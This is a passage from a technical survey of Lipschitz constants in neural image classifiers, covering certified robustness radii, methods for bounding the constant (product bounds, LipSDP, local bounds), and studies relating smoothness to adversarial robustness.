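The shortest Δ that achieves this raises one logit by M/2 and lowers the other by M/2, which gives it a length of M/√2. (Lowering z_c alone would take a length of M.) In general, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Δⱼ − Δ_c ≤ √2‖Δ‖, and the definition of L gives ‖Δ‖ ≤ L‖δ‖. Therefore M ≤ √2·L‖δ‖, or

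‖δ‖ ≥ M / (√2·L).

No shorter perturbation can change the label. The proof still works if L is only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but the certified radius is then smaller. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, credit this standard certificate to Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018). Like pointwise robustness, the certificate concerns the label the network assigns, whether or not that label is correct.

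For a linear classifier with the two logits ½(w·x + b) and −½(w·x + b), the Lipschitz constant L is ‖w‖/√2, so the certified radius equals the exact distance to the decision boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

An ℓ2 radius also gives a weak guarantee against ℓ∞ attacks. Changing each of n pixels by at most ε gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε√n, so the guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √n, or by 28 for an MNIST digit.

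### One rival class at a time

Only differences between logits affect the label, but L also depends on changes that all the logits share. Suppose a network has a single input x and the logits 11x and 9x. At x = 1 the margin is 2, and the label changes at x = 0, which is a distance of 1. The logit vector has a Lipschitz constant of √(11² + 9²) ≈ 14.2, so the certified radius is only 2 / (√2 × 14.2) ≈ 0.1. The difference between the logits, 2x, has a Lipschitz constant of 2, which gives the correct distance of 2 / 2 = 1.

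Bounding each difference z_c − zⱼ separately is therefore better. If Lⱼ is the Lipschitz constant of that difference, the certified radius is the smallest value of (z_c(x) − zⱼ(x)) / Lⱼ over all rival classes j. This is never smaller than M / (√2·L), because Lⱼ is at most √2·L. The class that sets the radius may not be the runner-up, because a class with a lower logit can have a larger Lⱼ. MALT picks its targets by distance instead of by logit for the same reason.

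Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a local version of this guarantee. Let Lⱼ(R) be the largest length of the gradient of z_c − zⱼ within distance R of x. A perturbation no longer than R can reduce z_c − zⱼ by at most Lⱼ(R) times its length. The label therefore cannot change under any perturbation shorter than both R and the smallest value of (z_c(x) − zⱼ(x)) / Lⱼ(R) over the other classes j. This holds for every R, so one can choose the R that gives the largest guaranteed distance.

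Suppose there is one rival class, the gap is 3, and the steepest slope within distance R is 1 + R. With R = 0.5, the ratio of gap to slope is 3 / 1.5 = 2, but the guarantee reaches only to 0.5 because nothing is known about the slope farther out. With R = 2, the ratio is 3 / 3 = 1, so the guarantee reaches to 1. The best choice is R of about 1.3, where the ratio equals R.

Hein and Andriushchenko stated the theorem for any ℓp norm, with the gradient measured in the dual norm, and for classifiers with continuous derivatives. For ReLU networks, the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between class scores replaces the largest gradient. They argued that a good robust classifier would be nearly constant over large regions and change sharply between them. The sharp changes alone would determine its global Lipschitz constant, while its local constant could be small around most pictures.

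The test used networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and a smoothed ReLU. Within distance R of a picture, a unit's weighted sum can change by at most R times the length of its weight vector, so the slope of its activation stays within a known interval. These intervals give an upper bound on Lⱼ(R). The table shows the certified radius from the global bound as a fraction of the radius from the local one, averaged over test pictures.

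| Regularisation in training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout (switching off random units) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Penalty on gradient differences between classes | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The local guarantee was better in every case, by a factor of up to almost eight. Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global bounds would be too coarse for deep networks. Their own calculation is also hard to extend to deep networks, because it requires treating almost every path through the network separately.

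### Multiplying the layers

All these guarantees require an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant. The simplest one dates from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues bounded each layer of AlexNet separately. A layer that computes max(0, Wx + b) can stretch a difference between two inputs by at most the spectral norm of W, because the constant b cancels and a ReLU never increases a difference. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block, never increases one either. If one layer stretches differences by at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two layers together stretch them by at most 6. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

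If a network's three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 1.5, the product of the norms is 9. For an image with a margin of 4, the certified radius is 4 / (√2 × 9) = 0.31. If the image is an MNIST digit, the corresponding ℓ∞ radius is 0.011.

For a convolutional layer, Szegedy and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the layer's matrix into small blocks and took the largest of the blocks' spectral norms. They obtained bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. They observed that instability can appear as early as the first layer, whose bound is above 1.

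The product of these numbers, which Szegedy and colleagues did not calculate, is about 790,000. This leaves out the contrast-normalisation layers, which have a separate bound. With a margin of 10, the certified radius would be about 0.000009. Changing one pixel by a single brightness level is a perturbation of length 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, over 400 times the certified radius, so the guarantee is too small to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues cautioned, however, that a large bound is not evidence that adversarial examples exist. They also suggested penalising the layer bounds during training, and others later developed this idea into networks designed to have small Lipschitz constants.

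Scaman and Virmaux (2018) showed in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* how to estimate the spectral norm of almost any layer with ordinary deep-learning software, using the power method. For a layer with matrix W, the method starts from a random vector v, then repeatedly replaces it with WᵀWv and rescales it to length 1. Each step strengthens the component of v in the direction that W stretches most. Backpropagation computes WᵀWv as the gradient of ½‖Wv‖², so the software never has to construct W explicitly. The estimate ‖Wv‖ approaches the spectral norm from below, so a strict guarantee must allow for the remaining error.

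The activation function can also contribute a factor below 1. Scaman and Virmaux gave the sigmoid a Lipschitz constant of 1, but Luo and colleagues point out that the exact value is 1/4. In a network with three sigmoid layers, this correction reduces the product bound by a factor of 64.

### Why the product is often too large

The product bound can be exact. In the two-unit network with f(x) = 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 1, the layers have norms √2 and √5, and their product, √10, is the true global constant. At (1, 0.5), f is 1.5. Since f is a difference between two logits, the certified radius is 1.5 / √10 = 0.47, close to the true ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary, 0.5.

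Other networks can be much less sensitive than the product suggests. Let the first layer multiply by the diagonal matrix diag(10, 0.1) and the second by diag(0.1, 10), with a ReLU in between. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100. But the network computes

(0.1·max(0, 10x₁), 10·max(0, 0.1x₂)) = (max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂)),

which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The second layer shrinks exactly the value that the first layer stretched. Dividing the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10, and doing the reverse for the second unit, leaves the function unchanged but turns both matrices into the identity. The product then falls from 100 to 1. So the product bound depends on how the weights happen to be scaled, as well as on what the network computes.

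The product is exact only if each layer's longest output, after the activation function, points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux calculated how loose the bound is when these directions are unrelated. Let u and v be random unit vectors with n entries, where u is the direction of the first layer's longest output and v is the direction that the next layer stretches most. The ReLUs can keep or remove each entry of u, so the largest possible overlap is the sum of the positive products uᵢvᵢ (or of the negative ones). The average size of uᵢvᵢ is 2/(πn), and about half the products are positive, so the sum is about 1/π.

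The product bound is then too large by a factor of about π for each activation layer, or π⁴ (nearly 100) for a network with five linear layers and four activation layers between them. This calculation assumes that each matrix stretches one direction far more than any other. Scaman and Virmaux described the result as the most improvement one could hope for, since trained layers are related to each other and are not dominated by a single direction.

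Scaman and Virmaux's own method, SeqLip, analyses neighbouring layers jointly. It splits the network into one factor per activation layer and, for each factor, finds the pattern of active units that stretches a vector most. It can try every pattern in layers of up to about 20 units. For larger layers it uses a greedy search, which came within 1% of the best pattern wherever Scaman and Virmaux could check. But Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) observe in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* that a search that misses the best pattern can return a value below the true Lipschitz constant. The greedy version therefore does not guarantee an upper bound.

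### The exact constant

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can compute it for every such network in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

The difficulty of computing a Lipschitz constant exactly is easiest to see in a network with one output, f(x) = Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x), whose weight vectors wᵢ are linearly independent. Every combination of active and inactive units then occurs somewhere in the input space. The gradient is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the active units, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest such sum over all subsets of units. Whether adding a vector lengthens a sum depends on which vectors are already in it, so the units cannot be considered one at a time. With 100 units, there are about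 10³⁰ subsets. Scaman and Virmaux proved that a fast method for this problem would also solve a known hard problem, minimising a concave quadratic function over a hypercube.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and exact methods can still work on small networks or small neighbourhoods. Jordan and Dimakis turned the problem into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. In the standard encoding of a ReLU, a variable a is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. If the unit's sum s is known to lie between −l and u, with both l and u positive, four linear inequalities describe its output h exactly:

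h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ s + l(1 − a).

The inequalities force h = s when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. The gradient is multiplied by the same a as it passes back through the unit, so similar inequalities can describe that step. A solver can then search for the input with the largest gradient, and the problem remains linear when the gradient is measured in the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm.

Only units that might switch within the neighbourhood need such a variable, so a small neighbourhood is much easier to handle than the whole input space. Each additional variable can still double the number of cases. LipBaB finds the exact answer by branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases and discards those that cannot contain the maximum. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) classes both approaches as exponential-time algorithms.

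### Semidefinite programming

Fazlyab and colleagues found a compromise between the loose product and the intractable exact constant. Their method, LipSDP, replaces each activation function with a simple fact about it. Take any two inputs, and let a unit's sum differ by Δs between them and its output by Δh. A ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so Δh lies between 0 and Δs, and

Δh(Δs − Δh) ≥ 0.

LipSDP looks for the smallest ρ, together with a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 for each hidden unit, such that

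‖Δf‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + Σ 2tᵢΔhᵢ(Δsᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≤ 0

for all possible values of Δx and Δh. Here Δx and Δf are the differences in the network's input and output. In the actual network, every term of the sum is positive or zero, so removing the sum leaves ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖². The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most √ρ. Finding the best ρ and tᵢ is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem with the condition that a certain matrix has no eigenvalue of the wrong sign. Standard software can solve such problems reliably if they are not too large.

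For the layers diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), the choice t₁ = 0.01, t₂ = 100 and ρ = 1 turns the left-hand side into

−0.01(Δh₁ − 10Δx₁)² − 100(Δh₂ − 0.1Δx₂)²,

which is never positive. LipSDP therefore gives the exact constant of 1. The separate weights compensate for the uneven scaling that misleads the product bound. A cheaper version of LipSDP uses one weight for each layer, and in this example its bound is 50, only half the product.

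LipSDP can still be loose because it allows combinations of slopes that never occur. For example, the function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Exactly one of the two units is active at any nonzero x. But LipSDP uses only the fact that each unit's slope is between 0 and 1, so its bound must also cover the case where both slopes are 1 and the network computes 2x. LipSDP therefore gives a bound of 2, the same as the product bound.

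Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a version with extra terms linking pairs of units, and reported that its bounds almost coincided with a simple lower bound on the true constant. But this version is unsound, and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) avoids it because of published counterexamples. The extra terms imply that if two units' sums change by equal amounts, their outputs must also change by equal amounts. This is false for ReLUs. If one sum rises from 0 to 1 and another from −1 to 0, the first output rises by 1 and the second stays at 0. The reported agreement is therefore not evidence that the sound version, with one weight per unit, is equally accurate.

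### Deeper networks

The matrix in LipSDP's condition has a row for every input and every hidden unit, so it grows with each layer and the computation soon becomes impractical. One remedy is to split the network into blocks, bound each block with LipSDP and multiply the results, but this has the same weakness as the product bound wherever two blocks meet.

This loss can be avoided because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours, so most entries of the matrix are zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses this structure to replace the large condition with an equivalent set of smaller ones, without losing accuracy. EP-LipSDP, described in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), recasts the semidefinite program as an eigenvalue problem and also keeps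 the best bound.

Xu and Sivaranjani's method, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, goes through the network one layer at a time to bound its Lipschitz constant on a ball around a chosen input. A matrix summarises the earlier layers, so each step needs only a small semidefinite program, and the running time grows in proportion to depth. The fastest variant replaces these programs with formulas.

At each layer, the method first bounds how far every unit's sum can move within the ball. A ReLU has slope 1 if its sum stays positive and slope 0 if its sum stays negative. In the two-unit network, the sums at (0.2, 0.4) are −0.4 and −0.2. Within a distance of 0.1, each sum can change by at most √2 × 0.1, or about 0.14, so both units stay off and the local bound is zero. Within a distance of 0.2, each sum can change by up to about 0.28, so the second unit might switch on. The bound therefore rises to √2, which is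 less than half the global constant of √10.

Xu and Sivaranjani compared several methods on random fully connected networks with five inputs and two outputs. With 40 units per layer, SeqLip did not finish within ten minutes even for five layers. For networks with 30 to 70 layers of 60 to 120 units, ordinary LipSDP took more than the one-hour limit, so they ran it on blocks of ten layers. Their most accurate variant usually gave bounds close to the block version's, but its bound was more than 10⁷ times tighter on one network with 40 layers and more than 10⁹ times tighter on one with 60. The largest differences arose where the network was nearly flat around the chosen input. These differences come mainly from comparing a local bound with a global one, so they do not show that the global bound was wrong by such a factor.

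The gap to the product bound can be even larger. For a random network with 30 layers of 128 units, the product was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, about 2 × 10¹³ times the gradient norm of 0.0015 at the chosen input. As Xu and Sivaranjani shrank the ball around that input, the bounds from their two more accurate variants approached the gradient norm. No valid bound for the ball can be lower than the gradient norm at its centre, so these bounds were nearly the best possible for small balls.

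The improvement was far smaller on a trained classifier. Xu and Sivaranjani trained an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 128 units and a penalty on its input gradients. Its product bound was 236.4, so a digit with a margin of 10 would have a certified radius of 0.03. On a sample of 20 digits, the local bounds increased the average certified radius by a factor of 6.14, which would raise the radius in this example to about 0.18. The perturbations that fooled the small MNIST network of 2013 were much larger, with an average ℓ2 length of 1.6, although that was a different network.

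The method's developers ran these comparisons, and only on fully connected networks. Xu and Sivaranjani leave convolutional and residual networks, the usual designs for photographs, to future work. The widest networks they tested have 128 units per layer, while AlexNet has layers with 4,096.

### Estimates from sampled gradients

A quicker way to estimate a local constant is to compute the gradient at many random points near the picture and use the length of the longest one. This works for a network of any size, but it gives only a lower bound on the constant, because the longest gradient in the sample may be shorter than the longest in the neighbourhood. Dividing the margin by this estimate can therefore overstate the safe radius. Fazlyab and colleagues make this objection to CLEVER, a method that estimates local constants from sampled gradients. They say it scales well but does not guarantee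 an upper bound.

A function of one input shows how large the error can be. Suppose the predicted class leads by 1 everywhere within 0.1 of x, and its lead falls to −1 over a width of 0.0001 just beyond that distance on one side. A sample of 1,000 random points within 0.5 of x has a 90% chance of missing the steep part. All the sampled gradients are then zero, and the estimated radius is infinite. The global Lipschitz constant of 20,000 gives a valid but nearly useless radius of 0.00005. Hein and Andriushchenko's local guarantee gives 0.1, which is almost exactly right, because the slope is zero everywhere within that distance.

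Rounding causes the same problem even when the samples are not unlucky. If a classifier first rounds every pixel to black or white, its gradient is zero at almost every point, so sampling detects no sensitivity. Yet when a pixel moves from 0.49 to 0.51, the rest of the network receives 1 instead of 0. Such a classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant, so a method that computes true upper bounds could not return a finite one. Gradient masking can therefore make sampled estimates too low, just as it can make gradient-based attacks fail.

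In networks with many inputs, random points may also be unlike the points an attacker would choose. The gradients that Melamed and colleagues measured changed mainly along the direction of attack, and a random sample could miss that change completely. Searching for steep points with an optimiser gives a better lower bound on the Lipschitz constant than random sampling does, but it is still only a lower bound, because gradients computed at separate points, however many, can't guarantee that the network is no steeper between them.

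## Does a smaller Lipschitz constant mean fewer adversarial examples?

A certified radius applies to one image. To compare whole networks, we need the adversarial frequency, which is the share of images that have an adversarial example within the budget. Dirksen and colleagues state the usual expectation that networks with smaller Lipschitz constants are more robust. The margin guarantee supports this expectation only if the margins stay the same, and changes that lower the constant often shrink the margins too.

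### A bound on the adversarial frequency

Let L be the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the logits. An image with margin M has no adversarial example closer than M / (√2·L). If it fails at an ℓ2 budget of ε, then M / (√2·L) ≤ ε, so M ≤ √2·L·ε. This holds for every image that fails, and therefore

adversarial frequency ≤ share of images with a margin of at most √2·L·ε.

An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to ε√n, so for ℓ∞ attacks the threshold is √2·L·ε√n.

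Suppose five MNIST digits have margins of 1, 3, 6, 9 and 14. The table gives the threshold for three values of L and, in brackets, how many digits could fail.

| L | ℓ2 budget of 1 | ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 | ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 (1) | 7.9 (3) | 19.8 (5) |
| 1 | 1.4 (1) | 4.0 (2) | 9.9 (4) |
| 0.5 | 0.7 (0) | 2.0 (1) | 4.9 (2) |

These are upper limits. With L = 2 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, all five digits might have adversarial examples, or none might.

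The factor √n can make the ℓ∞ bound much too high. For example, a linear score that depends on one pixel, with a weight of 1, has an ℓ2 constant of 1. An ℓ∞ change of ε moves the score by at most ε, but the converted bound is 28ε. Luo and colleagues avoid the conversion by defining Lipschitz constants for any pair of norms. If L∞ is the constant with both input and output measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the difference between two logits can change by at most 2·L∞·ε. This bound replaces the threshold in the last two columns.

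The same inequality also limits the margin at the adversarial example. If an image has a margin of M and an attack within the budget gives it a different label with a margin of M′, then M + M′ ≤ √2·L·ε. A successful attack therefore always ends close to the decision boundary. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses this to detect attacks. Rejecting every input with a margin of at most √2·L·ε would catch all such adversarial examples, but would also reject ordinary images with margins that small.

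The inequality also implies that if an image with margin M has an adversarial example at distance r, the Lipschitz constant L is at least M / (√2·r). An image can therefore have a nearby adversarial example only if L is large compared with its margin, but a large L doesn't guarantee that such examples exist.

### Why the constant alone tells little

Multiplying the weights and constants of a network's last layer by 10 makes L and all the margins ten times larger, as with a linear classifier, but it changes no labels and leaves every adversarial example where it was. The threshold √2·L·ε also grows tenfold, so the same images have margins below it. *LiST* (2026) uses this fact in reverse, treating division of the logits by a number τ as division of L by τ.

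A small L is therefore no evidence of robustness unless the margins are known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) stresses that a large margin is also no evidence of robustness unless L is known to be small.

Ordinary training changes the scale of the logits. With two classes and a lead of 2 for the correct one, the loss is 0.13. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces it to 0.000000002, although the network is no more accurate or robust. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, derived a bound that shows both effects of the scale. The average loss under the worst perturbation of ℓ2 length ε is at most

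ordinary loss + √2·L·ε.

If the ordinary loss is 0.1, L is 1 and ε is 0.1, this comes to 0.24. A mislabeled image has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so at most 35% of images can be mislabeled under attack. Shrinking the logits reduces the second term but eventually raises the first. A network that gives all ten classes the same logit has L = 0, but it cannot distinguish the classes and its loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

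Defensive distillation, a 2016 defence, shows how rescaling can make a network appear robust. It divides the logits by a large number during training but not at test time. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it with a divisor of 50. On MNIST and on notMNIST, a collection of letters in many fonts, the distilled networks' loss gradients were usually so close to zero that FGSM returned the original image. When they aimed the attack at a chosen wrong class, the gradients no longer vanished and the distilled networks were as vulnerable as ordinary ones.

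The global constant can also come from regions of input space that contain no valid images. Suppose we add a unit to an MNIST network that computes max(0, s − 1,000), where s is the sum of the 784 pixel values, and connect it to one logit with a weight of 1,000. Since no pixel exceeds 1, s never exceeds 784, and the unit outputs 0 for every valid image. Where s is above 1,000, the unit adds a slope of 1,000 × √784 = 28,000 to the logit. This makes the global constant very large without creating new adversarial examples for any valid image.

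Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, proved under a mild assumption that a robust network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. Measuring local constants around real images excludes steep regions far from the data, but these constants still depend on the scale of the network's outputs. Multiplying all the outputs by 10 makes every local constant 10 times larger without changing which class the network predicts for any image.

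### Do the data leave room for a smooth classifier?

A classifier can combine large margins with small slopes only if images of different classes are far enough apart. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images of different classes in four datasets, including SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

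| Collection | Closest pair of a test and a training image | Closest pair of training images | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

(For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, they left out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.)

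If the classes are at least 2r apart, a robust classifier follows directly. For two classes, let

f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class) / 2r.

For a positive image, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. Moving the image by δ changes each distance by at most δ, so f changes by at most δ/r. The label therefore cannot change within distance r. On CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on perturbations. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy in robust networks comes from the training methods, not the task. They also object that the trade-off proved by Tsipras and colleagues depends on overlapping classes, whereas real image classes are separate.

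The measurements don't settle this, because a finite sample in many dimensions looks separated even if the underlying classes overlap. The data of Tsipras and colleagues would also look separated. With 10,000 weak features, two examples from different classes typically differ by more than 5 in at least one feature, so their ℓ∞ distance exceeds 5. Yet the attack only has to shift each feature by 0.06, and no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust to that shift. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the full classes may lie closer together than the samples, but they expect images that close to be too rare to matter in a test set.

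Their formula also requires the distance from a new image to each complete class. If distances are measured only to the training images, the formula gives each new image the label of the nearest training image, which can be wrong no matter how far apart the classes are.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that a robust classifier can exist even when learning it is much harder than learning an accurate one. In its construction, the sign of one feature always gives the label, so a linear classifier can learn to predict it perfectly. The label is also a function φ of the signs of other features, and a classifier that uses φ withstands any perturbation smaller than 1, which cannot flip those signs. But φ can be hard to learn, because an arbitrary function of 30 signs has a separate value for each of about a billion combinations.

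### Constants measured around images

In *Explaining Adversarial Examples by Local Properties of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Aghdam, Heravi and Puig (2017) examined local Lipschitz constants in four ImageNet networks, including AlexNet and GoogLeNet, and two traffic-sign networks. For each network, they took 300 images that it classified correctly with over 99% confidence. They added random noise of ℓ2 lengths up to 20, with 100 noise patterns at each length, and compared the change in a late layer's output with the change in the input. After they normalised both, the ratio of output change to input change was usually below 1. They concluded that the networks mostly map perturbed images closer to the original, so a large global constant may not explain adversarial examples.

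This experiment cannot show that the networks are locally insensitive, because random noise rarely points in a sensitive direction. AlexNet's input has 196,608 values by Aghdam and colleagues' count. With that many inputs, a random step changes a linear score only about 1/443 as much as the worst step of the same length. The value 1 also has no special meaning, because dividing a layer's outputs by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 10 changes the ratio tenfold without changing any labels.

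Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, estimated the Lipschitz constant in three ways throughout training. The largest spectral norm of the input gradients at the training images gives a lower bound, and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound. The third estimate, which lies between these bounds, is the largest gradient norm over a larger set that also included test images and random blends of images.

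They trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST1D, a small one-dimensional counterpart of MNIST. With 256 units per layer, the lower bound grew to 63 times its initial value and the upper bound to 66 times. With 65,536 units per layer, the lower bound grew to 40 times its initial value and the upper bound to 10 times. The value on the bigger set stayed much closer to the lower bound. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, the upper bound was already about 10²⁷ before training, and the gap between the bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude.

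Khromov and Singh think the lower bound on a network's Lipschitz constant describes its behaviour near the data better than the upper bound does. In a toy problem with two inputs, the lower bound was 136, the upper bound was 389, and the largest slope among a million sampled points was 144. The slope was steepest near the decision boundary, which ran close to the training points. For a smaller ImageNet network, Khromov and Singh blended the 1,000 images with the largest gradients, and the blends had gradient norms less than twice as large as those of ordinary training images. Adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 images also raised the lower bound only slightly. A deliberate search for steep points could still find larger values than these tests did.

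The Lipschitz constants probably grew during training partly because the logits grew. But they also grew under a squared-error loss, which gives the outputs fixed targets, so endless logit growth cannot be the whole explanation. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability on test images increased late in training, which fits a growing constant. Khromov and Singh measured neither margins nor attack success, so their results don't show whether the ratio of margin to slope fell.

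In convolutional networks for CIFAR-100, all three measures rose with width, peaked where the network had just enough parameters to fit its training data, and then fell. The loss on test images followed the same pattern. A small constant can also be a sign that the network has failed to fit its training data. As Khromov and Singh shuffled more of the CIFAR-10 labels, the constant rose while the network could still memorise them, then fell once there were too many random labels to memorise and the outputs became flatter.

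Xu and Sivaranjani compared local Lipschitz constants with attack success in two networks, one trained ordinarily and one trained for robustness. They attacked both with ℓ2 PGD at eight budgets from 1/256 to 1/2, then computed certified upper bounds on the local constants over regions of matching sizes. The bounds tracked the networks' failure rates. Because they are true upper bounds, gradient masking could not have made them too low, as it can with estimates from sampled gradients. But two networks are too few to establish a general relation, and the robust training may have changed other properties besides the local constants.

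### Ten training methods compared

Yang and colleagues made a broader comparison. For each test image, they used ten gradient steps to search the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε for the point x′ that maximised

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞,

where f is the network's output vector. They averaged the results over the test set and measured accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack. These are the figures for CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, or about 8/255:

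| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Average local constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 425.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| Local linearity penalty | 91.4% | 22.1% | 94.7 |
| RST, λ = 0.5 | 85.1% | 39.6% | 20.7 |
| RST, λ = 1 | 84.6% | 40.9% | 23.2 |
| RST, λ = 2 | 83.9% | 41.8% | 23.8 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.0 |
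| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.6% | 46.6% | 22.4 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 |

Robust self-training (RST) combines a loss on clean images with a loss on perturbed ones, and a larger λ gives the perturbed images more weight. TRADES penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and its perturbed version, and a larger β strengthens the penalty.

Yang and colleagues concluded that smoother networks are usually more robust. Over all ten rows, the rank correlation between a low Lipschitz constant and high accuracy under attack is 0.68, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the networks identically. Most of this correlation comes from the difference between the first three rows and the rest. Among the seven networks trained with RST, adversarial training or TRADES, it is only 0.11.

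Some smoother networks were clearly less robust:

- On CIFAR-10, RST with λ = 0.5 gave a smaller constant than adversarial training (20.7 compared with 26.2), but accuracy under attack was four percentage points lower.
- The gradient penalty and TRADES with β = 1 gave nearly the same constant, yet accuracy under attack was 21.3% with one and 43.7% with the other.
- On Restricted ImageNet, the gradient penalty gave a constant of 887 and 62.1% accuracy under attack. With TRADES at β = 1, the constant was 2,145 and the accuracy was 79.9%.
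- On a small MNIST network, raising β from 3 to 6 reduced the constant from 7.8 to 2.9, but accuracy under attack fell from 96.7% to 93.7%.

In the MNIST case, clean accuracy also fell, from 99.0% to 97.5%, but this explains only about half of the drop in accuracy under attack. The attack fooled about 2.3% of the digits that the first network classified correctly and 4.0% of those that the second did. Shrinking margins could explain the rest, but this is a guess, because Yang and colleagues did not report margins or divide the constants by them. The average constant can also be small even if the network is very steep around a minority of images, and the frequency of adversarial examples depends on how many such images there are.

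The attack was much stronger than FGSM, and Yang and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a second multi-step attack. But their search for the local constant used the same kind of gradient steps as the attack. Gradient masking would make both the search and the attack fail, so a masked network would appear smooth and robust. Some of the correlation could therefore come from the measurement method.

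Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to adversarial training, RST and two versions of TRADES. On SVHN, dropout lowered the Lipschitz constant and raised accuracy under attack in all four cases. With TRADES at β = 3, for example, the constant fell from 10.2 to 5.0 and accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, dropout did the same for both versions of TRADES, but for adversarial training and RST it raised the constant and slightly lowered accuracy under attack. The constant and accuracy under attack moved in opposite directions in all eight comparisons. This is better evidence than a comparison of different methods because only dropout changed each time. But dropout also reduces overfitting, which could improve smoothness and robustness separately.

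### Lowering the constant on purpose

Robust training methods are designed to increase robustness, so the smaller Lipschitz constants they produce may be only a by-product. Training only for smaller slopes is a better test of whether smaller constants cause robustness. The gradient penalty in Yang and colleagues' comparison comes close to this. It reduced the average local Lipschitz constant on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 15 and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 21.3%, but lowered clean accuracy by 13 percentage points.

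Ross and Doshi-Velez had earlier tested a similar penalty, which adds the squared length of the loss gradient to the training loss. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, with the penalty's strength chosen to keep validation accuracy at 97% or more of its ordinary level. The penalised networks held up well against FGSM examples made for other networks, often better than adversarially trained networks did when the perturbation limit was above 0.3. But they seemed vulnerable to examples made for them specifically. An attacker with access to the network would use those examples, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the penalty lowers adversarial frequency.

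A penalty on the loss gradient also differs from a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the logits by a large number increases the Lipschitz constant, but it can shrink the loss gradient on correctly classified images almost to zero. In practice, the penalised networks gave wrong classes higher probabilities than ordinary networks did, so training had not shrunk their loss gradients this way. One likely reason is that the same rescaling increases the loss gradient on misclassified images.

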